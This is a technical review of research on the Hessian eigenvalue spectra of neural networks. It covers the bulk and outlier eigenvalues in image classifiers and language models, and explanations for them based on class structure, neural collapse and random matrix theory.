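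With tanh units, the match holds only for two clusters. At 20 clusters, the gap gives 3 outliers and the ratio gives 4. The number of classes therefore predicts the number of outliers well in these ReLU networks, but not in general. Later sections discuss why the two numbers are related.

### Image classifiers with millions of parameters

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum during training in image classifiers with 460,000 to tens of millions of parameters. At random initialization, large negative eigenvalues dominated. In a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, these had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of training. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, which leaves fewer than 46 others in a network with 460,000 parameters.

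Negative curvature sometimes remained substantial. At the end of training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434 in the paper's units, and the positive eigenvalues to 0.449. Squaring the eigenvalues first, which gives more weight to large ones, made the totals 0.025 for the negative and 0.036 for the positive. On CIFAR-10 the squared totals were 0.025 and 0.179, a smaller negative share that is much closer to the earlier results on small networks. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the negative eigenvalues in those results were small because the datasets were tiny, so a network could fit them almost perfectly. This is consistent with all negative curvature here coming from R, which shrinks as the errors do.

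On ImageNet, the trace would be close to zero despite plenty of curvature, because the difference between 0.449 and 0.434 is less than 2% of their sum. The positive and negative totals may be less balanced than these figures suggest. If they were computed from the smoothed density, each zero eigenvalue was spread into a bump centered on zero, which added the same amount to both totals. Smoothing affects the squared totals less, and they show a clearer excess of positive curvature.

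The eigenvalues near zero also matter because there are so many of them. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, those in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the total absolute curvature. Similarly, in the made-up spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 of 0.001, the small eigenvalues make up about half of the trace.

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of examples. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed it, a few eigenvalues became much larger than the rest. Adding it to networks without it pulled the outliers back towards the bulk. The effect appeared in a ResNet-32 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. To test the cause, they computed the means and variances over the whole dataset instead of each batch. Strong outliers returned and training became much slower.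 The top eigenvalue stayed about the same, so it could not by itself show that its size relative to the rest of the spectrum had changed.

Papyan nevertheless found clear outliers in VGG11, where he had replaced the dropout layers with batch normalisation, and in the standard ResNet-18, which uses it throughout. Part of the disagreement may come from how Ghorbani and colleagues measured outliers. For K classes, they expected K − 1 outliers, so they divided the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest. If there are K outliers of similar size, this ratio is close to 1 even though they are present. The disagreement may also arise because the effect of batch normalisation depends on which examples supply the means and variances, as their whole-dataset test showed. Batch normalisation clearly changes how far the largest eigenvalues spread out, but the evidence that it removes the gap below them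 is weaker.

### Training data, test data and the two parts of the Hessian

Papyan measured VGG11 networks trained on several standard image datasets, and each time the number of outliers was about the number of classes. Some negative eigenvalues remained after hundreds of passes through the training data, even though he had chosen the starting learning rate from 100 candidates and lowered it twice.

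He also computed the Hessian of the loss on test images, using the same trained weights. It too had a bulk and outliers, but its eigenvalues differed clearly in size from those of the training Hessian, although both Hessians are averages over examples. Any sharpness computed from the spectrum therefore depends on the data used, even when the weights are fixed.

To find where each part of the spectrum comes from, Papyan estimated the spectra of G and R separately for a VGG11 trained on 5,000 digits per class. The outliers of the full Hessian appeared at about the same positions in G and were absent from R. Most of the bulk came from R. The upper edge of the bulk came from R when the Hessian was computed on the training data and from G when it was computed on the test data.

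This division changes during training. On CIFAR-10, G grew at first, peaked around when the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible next to R. Since the outliers come from G, they should be most prominent around that peak, and a spectrum measured at the end of a long run can understate them.

### Language models

A language model is a classifier with thousands of classes, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It cannot reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the same text can continue in many ways.

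Granziol and Juarev found isolated outliers in Pythia-160M, using passages of up to 2,048 tokens and reorthogonalising at every Lanczos step. In Pythia-1.4B, the spectrum was fairly consistent over a tenfold range of step sizes. They take this as a sign that curvature is more stable in larger models, but two models are weak evidence for a trend with size.

A team that measured the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model found very large negative eigenvalues. The team reads these as evidence that the model has not memorised the test passages, and suggests a link to hallucination. But large negative eigenvalues only show that the weights are not at a minimum of the loss on those passages. Ghorbani and colleagues found substantial negative curvature in an ImageNet classifier even on its own training data.

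Granziol and Juarev call this plot "only indicative", because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model and could not repeat the run with more data. The run also took only ten Lanczos steps. By a rule of thumb in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, which is a hundredth for ten steps. When large eigenvalues of both signs are present, the effective number of steps is about half, and the limit rises to a twenty-fifth. Nearly all of the 120 billion eigenvalues probably lie below that limit. The passages were also only 64 tokens long. Predictions tend to be worse with so little context, and larger errors give more weight to R. The run can show that directions of strong positive and strong negative curvature exist on this text, but not the shape of the bulk, the number of outliers, or the spectrum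 on the training data.

Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on a much smaller model, a transformer with 168 million parameters that they had trained on 3 billion tokens of web text. Each Hessian-vector product used 10 million tokens, and using 100 million gave much the same spectrum for G. Because Lanczos lost accuracy after about 100 steps without reorthogonalisation, they stored every vector, which took 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. This let them resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest.

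The spectrum often had two parts, a head and a tail, that met at around the 8,192nd eigenvalue, a number equal to the vocabulary size. The eigenvectors of the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which produces the score for each token. Those of the tail were spread over all types of layer roughly in proportion to their parameter counts. If the eigenvalues in the head are counted as outliers, there are thousands of them, but they make up only 0.005% of the total. The remaining 99.995% is consistent with the share that Ghorbani and colleagues reported for image classifiers.

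The tail followed a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α), where α was about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for the full Hessian. α hardly changed between the middle and the end of training, or between batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. With an exponent of 0.96, each tenfold range of ranks adds about 10% more to the trace than the range before it, although the individual eigenvalues are much smaller.

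Meterez and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each gradient component by a running estimate of its typical size, so they also measured the Hessian rescaled to account for this division. The rescaling left the exponent of the tail unchanged but altered the head. At the largest batch size, the concentration in the unembedding layer disappeared, and extreme eigenvalues of both signs emerged, with the negative ones significantly larger in magnitude. The eigenvectors of these outliers lay almost entirely in one type of layer inside the transformer blocks. The researchers suspect that the outliers come from units there that almost never activate, for which Adam divides by nearly zero, in which case they would be unrelated to classes or tokens.

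### A gap or a smooth decay

A spectrum can look like a bulk with outliers even if no gap separates the two. Suppose a million eigenvalues follow the smooth rule λᵢ = 100/i. The largest are 100, 50, 33 and 25, which would appear as separate spikes on an ordinary plot. Only 100 eigenvalues are 1 or larger, so the other 99.99% are less than a hundredth of the largest. A few isolated spikes and a huge share of eigenvalues near zero are therefore not evidence of a gap.

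The counts in the cluster experiments are better evidence of a gap. Under this smooth rule, both the largest gap and the largest ratio come right after the first eigenvalue, so both methods would count one outlier whatever the number of classes. With 50 clusters, the methods instead counted 50 and 51 outliers in all three ReLU settings, so these networks do have a gap that smooth decay would not produce. Papyan's separate spectra of G and R support the same conclusion for larger image classifiers, because they show that the outliers and most of the bulk have different sources.

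Meterez and colleagues describe power-law-like behaviour on both sides of the boundary in their language model, so the boundary is a change of slope. Locating it requires logarithmic axes and far more than ten Lanczos steps. Whether to call the head "outliers" is then partly a matter of convention. In 2025, Tang and colleagues reported power-law spectra in both image and language models. Their results are discussed in a later section.

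Papyan had also found a power law in the R of a VGG11 on test digits. Its density fell as |λ|^(−2.7) when he estimated the spectrum directly and as |λ|^(−2.2) when he estimated it on a logarithmic scale. A density that falls as |λ|^(−β) corresponds to eigenvalues that fall with rank as i^(−1/(β−1)), so these fits give exponents of 0.59 and 0.83. The 0.65 that Meterez and colleagues measured for the full Hessian lies between them. This agreement is suggestive, but the two fits to the same matrix differ so much that many other values would also have fallen between them.

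If the spectrum of G decays faster than that of the full Hessian, R must account for a growing share of the curvature further down the tail, which would extend Papyan's finding to language models. The run with the largest batches does not fit this pattern well, because its spectra for G and the full Hessian agreed best in the tail.

*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) reports spectra of G for three small classifiers: a fully connected network with 20,000 parameters on MNIST, a LeNet with 40,000 on pictures of clothing, and a ResNet with 300,000 on CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues fell roughly exponentially, and the curves varied little across five random starting vectors. An exponential falls faster than any power law, so this seems to contradict the language-model result. The plotting method could explain part of the difference. Lanczos returns one node per step, and each of the small nodes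 stands for many eigenvalues. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the last node after 1,200 steps lies near eigenvalue number 1.4 million. Plotting that node at rank 1,200 would make the decay look far too steep. Meterez and colleagues avoid this by estimating each node's true rank from the node weights.

### What changes with data, architecture and loss

The concentration of eigenvalues near zero is the most general of these findings. It appeared in every trained network described above that researchers measured in enough detail to tell, and Sagun and colleagues saw it even at random starting weights. The size and number of the outliers vary much more.

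The size of the outliers depends on how hard the data are to separate. In the 2016 experiments with two clusters, spreading the clusters until they overlapped made the top two eigenvalues grow. The increase exceeded the variation over more than 5,000 random starting points, and the weights had similar norms throughout, so larger weights alone do not explain the increase. Replacing the digits with random patterns also changed the spectrum, both before and after training.

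Much less is known about the effect of the loss function. A toy network trained on the two clusters had the same outliers and the same concentration at zero with squared error as with cross-entropy. The larger classifiers and the language models all used cross-entropy, so there is little evidence that their spectra would look the same with another loss.

The activation function and batch normalisation both affect the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, from a ResNet-32, and all the eigenvalues moved substantially towards zero. This surprised them because earlier pictures of the loss surface had suggested that residual connections make it smoother.

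Curvature can either fall or rise when the learning rate is lowered. In the ResNet-32, the large eigenvalues shrank after a sudden cut in the learning rate at step 40,000, and the new spectrum was stable. In the language model of Meterez and colleagues, curvature grew again as the learning rate gradually declined. The two experiments differ in architecture, data, optimiser and schedule, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the opposite results.

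## The explanation from data: few samples and fewer classes

Sagun and colleagues suggested that the bulk of the spectrum depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data. Later researchers extended this idea, arguing that the training set limits how many directions can be steep. When a network has far more parameters than training examples, as it often does, most directions in parameter space don't change its outputs on those examples to first order, so the Gauss–Newton term G has no curvature along them. The outliers arise because examples of the same class have similar gradients, so their curvature adds up along a few shared directions.

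### How many eigenvalues of G can be non-zero

In a network with C outputs, each training example adds a term JᵀAJ to G. J is the C × P table of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and A is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. A direction v affects this term only through Jv, a list of C numbers, so the term has rank at most C. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so with N examples

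rank(G) ≤ NC

In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) writes G as ΔΔᵀ/N, where Δ has P rows and NC columns, so the rank of G is at most NC. If P is larger than NC, at least P − NC eigenvalues of G are exactly zero. The two-weight model is the smallest case, with one example and one output, so G has rank 1 and one of its two eigenvalues is always 0.

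For a VGG11 with 28 million parameters, 50,000 training images and 10 classes, NC is 500,000, so at least 27.5 million eigenvalues of G (98.2%) are exactly zero. With cross-entropy, G has at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, because adding the same number to every output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, which limits the rank of A to C − 1.

Papyan attributes the concentration of eigenvalues at zero to this excess of parameters over examples. But the bound applies only to G, not to the residual term R, so a direction in which G is flat can still be curved in the full Hessian. The bound also allows 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, but measurements show about ten outliers, so something else must explain why so few are large.

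### Why classes produce outliers

Papyan's answer starts from a different way of writing G. Take an example of class c, and compute the gradient of its loss as if its label were k instead. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, calls this an extended gradient. It equals Jᵀ(p − eₖ), where p lists the network's probabilities and eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. For cross-entropy, the matrix A is

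diag(p) − ppᵀ = Σₖ pₖ (p − eₖ)(p − eₖ)ᵀ

G is therefore the average of ggᵀ over all extended gradients g, with each would-be label weighted by the probability the network gives it.

This average is a second moment, not a covariance, because it doesn't subtract the mean gradient. The difference matters a great deal in high dimensions. Suppose vectors in a million dimensions have a total variance of 1, spread evenly, and a mean of length 0.1. Every eigenvalue of their covariance is 0.000001. The second moment adds 0.01 in the direction of the mean, which increases the trace by only 1% but makes the eigenvalue in that direction about 10,000 times larger than the others.

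Papyan groups the extended gradients by true class c and would-be label k. Averaging over the examples in each group gives the cross-class means. Averaging these over the wrong labels k ≠ c gives a mean for each class, and averaging the class means gives the global mean. G then splits exactly into a part for each level of averaging, plus a small part from the gradients with the correct label.

| Part of G | What it contains | Maximum rank | With ten classes | Feature Papyan attributes to it |
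|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | The class means | C | 10 | The top outlier and C − 1 further outliers |
| Cross-class | Differences between cross-class means and their class mean | C(C − 2) | 80 | A group of about C² eigenvalues |
| Within-class | Differences between examples in the same group | N(C − 1) | 450,000 for N = 50,000 | The main bulk of G |

The top outlier is well separated from the others when the class means share a component. If ten class means have length one and the cosine between any two is 0.2, their second moment has one eigenvalue of 0.28, along the global mean, and nine of 0.08.

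Papyan's schematic spectrum contains 1 + (C − 1) + C(C − 1) = C² eigenvalues outside the main bulk, or 100 for ten classes. The true maximum is C(C − 1), or 90. For any example, the probability-weighted extended gradients sum to zero, so the mean gradient with the correct label points in exactly the opposite direction to the class mean. The small fourth part of G therefore adds no new directions.

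### Removing one part at a time

Papyan tests these attributions with knockouts, in which he removes one part of G and checks which feature of the spectrum disappears. He removes the part either by subtracting it from G or by projecting out every direction it spans. In a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, knocking out the class part eliminated the C outliers, knocking out the cross-class part eliminated the smaller group, and knocking out the within-class part eliminated the main bulk.

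This test would have failed if gradients had not been similar within classes, because the class means would have been close to zero and subtracting them would have left the outliers in place. In 2019, Papyan compared the eigenvalues of the class part with the outliers of G for networks of three architectures on three datasets, with 10 to 5,000 examples per class. The class part's eigenvalues were usually close to the outliers and always below them. They can be computed from the C × C matrix of inner products between class means, without an eigenvalue computation on the full parameter space.

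The group of C² eigenvalues is harder to see. Papyan's schematic places it above the main bulk, but in this VGG11 it lay below the bulk, and he needed a logarithmic scale to find it. The group and the bulk merged as he added examples and separated as training went on. Calling all C² eigenvalues outliers is therefore misleading, although the C largest are outliers.

### A simpler model with clustered gradients

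Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, derive outliers from fewer assumptions. They study the gradients of the logits (the outputs before softmax) with respect to the parameters. In fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU or tanh units, the gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions for different examples, while the gradients of different logits were almost perpendicular. This was already true at random initialization.

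They therefore write each gradient of logit k as a shared vector cₖ plus random noise that differs between examples. Leaving out R, the Hessian becomes

Σₖₗ cₖ Mₖₗ cₗᵀ + noise, where M is the average of diag(p) − ppᵀ

The sum has rank at most C however many examples there are. If the shared vectors are long compared with the noise, the sum's nonzero eigenvalues are separate from the bulk that the noise creates. Fort and Ganguli simulated this with 1,000 parameters, 300 examples and 10 classes, and obtained a bulk and nine outliers. They write that shared vectors of unequal length would give ten outliers. The sum itself cannot produce ten, because the rows of M add up to zero, which limits the rank to C − 1 whatever the lengths.

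The model also explains why G grows and then shrinks during training, as Papyan observed on CIFAR-10. Logit gradients get longer, which raises the curvature, while the probabilities approach 0 or 1, which shrinks M. But the model leaves out R and uses random noise, so its bulk has little relation to the measured bulk.

Papyan found that his extended gradients cluster by would-be label early in training but by true class later. In two ImageNet classifiers the change came at around epochs 10 and 18. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) describes the same difference between initialization and the minimum. Fort and Ganguli saw clustering by logit even after training, but they measured the gradients of individual logits, so their result conflicts less with Papyan's than it seems to. Once a network gives nearly all the probability to the right class c, the extended gradient for would-be label k is close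 to the gradient of logit c minus that of logit k, up to sign. All the extended gradients of class c then share the gradient of logit c, even if the gradients of different logits are perpendicular. Those with would-be label k likewise share the gradient of logit k, which is equally large, so the simple model predicts equally strong clustering by true class and by would-be label. For clustering by true class to be stronger, the logit gradients must also depend on the class of the example, and Fort and Ganguli did find somewhat tighter clusters among examples of the logit's own class.

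### Neural collapse as the source

In classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their data, the last hidden layer often gives nearly the same features to every example of a class, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible. This is called neural collapse, and it can extend to earlier layers. Garrod and Keating (2024) argue in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* that neural collapse causes the outliers.

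A simplified model treats the features entering the last L layers as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. With linear layers, squared error and a small penalty on the size of weights and features, the best solutions are collapsed. The Hessian for one layer's weights is then a Kronecker product of two matrices, so its eigenvalues are the products of each eigenvalue of one matrix with each eigenvalue of the other. One matrix describes the features entering the layer, and the other describes how the layer's output affects the network's output. After collapse, each matrix has rank C and its non-zero eigenvalues are equal. The layer's Hessian therefore has exactly C² non-zero eigenvalues, all equal, and its eigenvectors are products of class means.

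With cross-entropy, the non-zero eigenvalues split into three sizes. Relative to the largest, and to leading order when the penalty is weak, they are:

- 1, occurring once
- (C − 1)/C, occurring C − 1 times
- 1/C, occurring C² − 3C + 1 times

For ten classes, this gives one eigenvalue of 1, nine of 0.9 and 71 of 0.1, close to Papyan's pattern. The top eigenvector is the sum of the class directions, which is consistent with Papyan, who attributes the top outlier to the global mean. But the top eigenvalue is only 11% above the next nine, while Papyan's schematic shows a clear gap. These eigenvalues also number 81 instead of C² = 100. Garrod and Keating say the shortfall comes from their linear layers and that ReLU units would raise the number to C². With collapsed features and cross-entropy, though, the number cannot exceed C(C − 1), for the same reason as in Papyan's decomposition.

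The theory was tested on a ResNet-20 followed by several fully connected layers, trained on MNIST mainly with squared error, which most of the theory also assumes. The predicted vectors quickly became close to true eigenvectors of a layer's Hessian, and 100 outliers appeared early in training. The outliers later became more similar in size but remained somewhat unequal.

These results show that collapse is enough to produce outliers, but not that outliers require it. Fort and Ganguli found clustered gradients before any training. The theory also makes strong assumptions. In deep versions of the model with ReLU layers or cross-entropy, collapsed solutions are not optimal, although training often finds them. The extension from one layer to the whole network assumes that the number of collapsed layers goes to infinity and that all blocks of the Hessian have comparable size. As in the two-weight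 model, R is zero within a single layer but not in the interactions between layers.

### Eigenvalues calculated from the inputs and labels

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, calculate the size of the eigenvalues as well as their number. They study linear networks with squared error and approximate the Hessian by G. They also assume whitened inputs, meaning that every input direction has the same variance s and no two are correlated. For two layers, the eigenvalues of G are

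λᵢⱼ = s (σᵢ² + τⱼ²)

where σᵢ and τⱼ are the singular values of the two weight matrices, the factors by which each matrix stretches its principal directions. With one weight per layer and s = 1, this is the a² + b² of the two-weight model.

For L layers that share the same non-zero singular values, an exact fit to one-hot labels gives

λ_max = L s^(1/L) α^(1 − 1/L)

where α is the share of training examples in the largest class. With four layers and s = 1, the top eigenvalue is 0.71 for ten equal classes and 2.38 if half the examples belong to one class. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so more data with the same statistics should leave the sharpness unchanged. Singh and colleagues note that this disagrees with experiments by Cohen and colleagues, in which sharpness rose with the size of the dataset.

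The paper's upper limit of k² non-zero eigenvalues, where k is the width of the narrowest layer, is too low. A network with two whitened inputs, one hidden unit and one output has k = 1, yet G has two non-zero eigenvalues, s(|a|² + b²) and sb², where a holds the two input weights and b is the output weight. The second comes from changing the input weights in a direction perpendicular to a. When the ten outputs are the narrowest layer, the limit would again be C² = 100, but with 784 whitened inputs there can be 7,840 non-zero eigenvalues. In a balanced four-layer network, most of these are still about a quarter the size of the largest. Having few classes is therefore not enough to give a linear network a spectrum with few large eigenvalues. The inputs must also vary much more in some directions than in others, as real images do.

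In experiments on subsets of 5,000 images, sharpness rose with class imbalance, as predicted, when the inputs were whitened. This also held in networks with standard initialization, and approximately in networks with tanh units. With the original images, sharpness did not vary consistently with the largest class share.

### Editing a network along its outliers

If outliers encode differences between classes, moving the weights along their eigenvectors should change the network's accuracy on particular classes. *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) tested this on a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters and 84.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Vigna and Bontemps estimated nine leading eigenvectors, measured how a small step along each changed the accuracy on every class, and chose a combination of steps that favoured the weak classes. They then repeated the procedure from the new weights.

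After eight such edits, accuracy on images not used to choose the edits had risen from 68.6% to 76.1% for cats and from 69.0% to 74.9% for dogs. Accuracy on horses fell from 90.5% to 84.0%, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The standard deviation of accuracy across classes fell by 36%, from 8.57 to 5.52 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, edits along 45 directions reduced it by only 1.6%.

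These results show that outlier directions affect classes differently, but not that class information is confined to them. Vigna and Bontemps tested this by moving the weights a total distance of 2 in random directions perpendicular to the nine outlier eigenvectors, and neither loss nor accuracy changed noticeably. This is weak evidence of confinement, because a random direction in 23.6 million dimensions has almost no component along nine given directions. Their eigenvalues imply that, if this component had not been removed, the outliers would still have raised the loss by only about 0.0002 on average. A more informative test was to fine-tune the edited network with gradients kept perpendicular to the nine directions, which they recomputed once per epoch. Accuracy on cats fell back to 71.0%, so the other directions do affect individual classes. Vigna and Bontemps suggest that the outlier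 directions rotate within each epoch, which could explain part of the drop.

The eigenvectors are rough estimates from ten Lanczos steps on 128 images, which for CIFAR-100 is little more than one image per class. The space they span differed by an average angle of 24 degrees from the one computed with 512 images. Ten steps return at most ten values, too few to show a group of C² eigenvalues or count the outliers reliably. This run returned eight clear outliers, one value near zero and one of −1.1. Vigna and Bontemps attribute the negative value to noise from the small sample. But Lanczos values always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix, so the loss on those 128 images probably curves downwards in some direction.

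Vigna and Bontemps interpret the value near zero as the global-mean direction, and credit Papyan with predicting that this direction gives the smallest of the C outliers, but Papyan states that the global mean causes the largest one. Either can happen, depending on how the class means are arranged. In a well-fitted network, the class means, weighted by how much probability each class loses to wrong labels, add up to approximately the negative of the loss gradient. At an exact minimum of the loss, the weighted means therefore almost cancel, leaving C − 1 outliers. With weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, training settles where the loss gradient is not zero, so a global mean can remain. Papyan used weight decay in his 2019 experiments. Vigna and Bontemps's interpretation could therefore be right for their network, but a single value near zero from ten steps is weak evidence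 for it.

### Regression, language models and small eigenvalues

Regression has no classes, so the number of outliers must come from something else. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies linear networks with several parallel pathways and finds that each dominant eigenvalue depends on one singular value of the target, the matrix the network has to learn. With a single pathway, the top eigenvalue is Lσ^(2 − 2/L), where σ is the largest singular value. This matches the formula of Singh and colleagues for whitened inputs with s = 1. These results suggest that the number of outliers is the number of strong components in the relation between inputs and outputs, which in classification with one-hot labels is tied to the number of classes. It is not known whether this holds for nonlinear regression networks. Garrod and Keating mention extensions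 of their model to regression, but their theorems on the spectrum cover only classification.

In next-token prediction, each token in the vocabulary is a class, and the language model of Meterez and colleagues had 8,192 of them. The head of its spectrum had about as many eigenvalues, mostly in the unembedding layer, and Fort and Ganguli's model offers a simple explanation. In that layer, the gradient of a token's score is the current feature vector in that token's row of weights and zero in every other row. Gradients for different tokens are therefore exactly perpendicular, and if the feature vectors share a large mean, gradients for the same token cluster together. This would give about 8,191 large eigenvalues.

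The rest of the account fits language models less well. A group of C² eigenvalues would number about 67 million, which is 40% of this model's parameter count. Papyan's analysis assumes equally common classes, but some tokens are far more common than others. Garrod and Keating's analysis requires layers at least as wide as the number of classes, which language models rarely have. The rank bound also doesn't restrict the spectrum here, because with the 10 million tokens that Meterez and colleagues used for each product, it allows about 82 billion non-zero eigenvalues, nearly 500 times the number of parameters.

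The largest gap in this explanation concerns the small non-zero eigenvalues. The rank bound counts exact zeros in G but doesn't determine the size of any other eigenvalue. Attributing the main bulk of G to within-class spread identifies its source but doesn't explain its shape. The class decomposition also leaves out R, the source of most of the full Hessian's bulk, so it cannot explain the power law that Papyan found in that bulk. A shortage of data cannot fully explain the bulk either, because the bulk persists even when samples outnumber parameters.

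## The explanation from random matrices

A large matrix filled with random numbers also has a bulk of eigenvalues, whose shape depends on a few properties, such as the matrix's dimensions and the variance of its entries. On the random-matrix view, noise produces the bulk in a network's Hessian spectrum, and signals strong enough to stand out from the noise produce the outliers. This view predicts where the bulk ends and how strong a signal must be to produce an eigenvalue beyond it, whereas the rank bound only counts zero eigenvalues of G.

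### Two laws for pure noise

Take N random vectors, each with P independent entries of mean zero and variance σ², and average their outer products ggᵀ. With unlimited vectors, every eigenvalue of the average would be σ². With finitely many, chance alone spreads the eigenvalues out. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, when P and N are both large and c = P/N, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)²

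with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ). If c is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. For c = 4 and σ = 1, three quarters are zero and the rest run from 1 to 9, although no direction is special. This law is the usual model for G, which is itself an average of outer products of gradients.

R can have negative eigenvalues, so its usual model is a symmetric random matrix whose entries are independent apart from that symmetry, with mean zero and variance s²/P. For large P, the eigenvalues follow the semicircle law, with density √(4s² − λ²) / (2πs²) between −2s and 2s.

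In *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, Pennington and Bahri (2017) model the Hessian as the sum of one matrix of each kind, for squared error at points where the gradient is zero. They assume that the eigenvectors of G and R are unrelated, as if one matrix had been rotated at random, so that the two separate spectra determine the spectrum of the sum. This assumption is strong, and it fails in the two-weight model with a = b, where G and R have the same eigenvectors.

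The model links negative curvature to the loss. R weights second derivatives by the residuals, so the radius of its semicircle grows as the square root of the loss. If there are fewer parameters than data points, all eigenvalues of G are positive and a small R cannot make any eigenvalue of the sum negative, so every point with zero gradient is a minimum below some threshold loss. Above that threshold, the lower edge of the bulk is below zero. The density near that edge rises as the square root of the distance from it, so the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the excess loss. Pennington and Bahri's simulations support this exponent. If there are more parameters than data points, some eigenvalues of G are exactly zero, and R spreads them to both sides of zero, so the Hessian has negative eigenvalues at any non-zero loss.

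### How a signal escapes the noise

Now suppose that the random vectors share a component. The noise still has variance 1 in every direction, but along one direction the mean square is ℓ instead of 1. Papyan's class means could play this part. In 2005, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved, for matrices with complex entries, that such a signal has no effect on the largest eigenvalue until it passes a sharp threshold. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, give a version for a shared mean. If ℓ is greater than 1 + √c, the largest eigenvalue is

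ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1)

and otherwise it stays at the edge of the bulk, (1 + √c)². For c = 4, the bulk ends at 9 and a signal must exceed 3 to escape. The table also gives the squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and the signal.

| Signal ℓ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.33 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 14.44 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 104.04 | 0.96 |

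A signal of 2 is twice as strong as the noise in any one direction, yet the top eigenvector contains no information about it. A signal of 10 is visible but produces an eigenvalue of 14.44, because the top eigenvector also picks up noise that happens to raise the eigenvalue. With 16 times as much data (c = 1/4), the same signal would produce an eigenvalue of 10.28.

In very large networks the threshold is easy to pass. If each of VGG11's 50,000 training images contributed one random gradient, c would be 560 and a signal would have to exceed about 25. But the noise is spread over 28 million directions, so a shared mean with less than a millionth of the noise's total squared length would be enough to produce an outlier. This helps explain why outliers are so common, provided the noise is spread evenly. If it is concentrated in fewer directions, the signal has to be stronger.

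### More realistic models

Liao and Mahoney study models whose output depends on a single weighted sum wᵀx of the inputs, as in logistic regression. The Hessian is then an average of the outer products xxᵀ, each weighted by the second derivative of the loss for that example. With squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, these weights are all equal and the Marchenko–Pastur law holds exactly. With logistic loss, the weights cannot exceed 1/4 and often vary little, so the spectrum still looks like Marchenko–Pastur. They warn that this resemblance is "not robust". With exponential loss, the weights have no upper limit, so in the limit of large matrices the bulk has no upper edge, and no signal eigenvalue can separate from it at the top.

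The bulk also split in two when half of the input directions had variance 1 and the other half had variance 4, even though the labels were assigned by coin flip. A second group of eigenvalues therefore does not prove class structure. Papyan's knockouts are better evidence of class structure in VGG11.

Some outliers come from the model's weights instead of the data. In logistic regression with weight vector w, the model makes confident predictions on examples with a large component along w. The loss has a small second derivative on these examples, which lowers the curvature along w. As w grows, an eigenvalue separates from the bottom of the bulk and later merges with it again. Its eigenvector still aligns more and more closely with w, so an eigenvector can contain information about the weights even when no gap separates its eigenvalue from the bulk.

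These results assume that w is independent of the training data, which training violates. They also cover no hidden layers.

### Outliers at the start of training and during it

Two recent papers add a hidden layer. Their main example is phase retrieval, where a model must find an unknown direction θ from examples with y = (θ·x)². Since θ and −θ give the same y, the average gradient at a random starting point contains almost no information about θ, but the Hessian can be informative.

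Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, analyse the Hessian at random initialization. Their "student" network has p hidden units with quadratic activations, and the data come from a "teacher" of the same type with p* units. With enough examples per input dimension, an eigenvalue leaves the lower edge of the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly towards the teacher's weights. Making the student wider generally reduces the number of examples required, although in a few settings it slightly increases it. For very wide students, the threshold approaches p*/2 examples per dimension. Annesi and colleagues suggest that width helps because the many random units average out some of the noise in the landscape.

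Width also changes the kind of transition. The alignment grows gradually from zero if the density vanishes as a square root at the edge, but jumps to a nonzero value at the threshold if the density vanishes exponentially. In networks of finite size, the discontinuous transition begins well before the predicted threshold, so the formula can overestimate how much data is required.

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) drops the assumption that the weights are independent of the data. It follows gradient descent on a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs and computes the Hessian on the same examples used for training. A negative outlier emerges after a fixed number of steps if the number of examples per dimension is above a threshold. Its eigenvector points partly towards the hidden features that gradient descent has not yet learned, so moving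 along it can take the weights out of the region where training has slowed.

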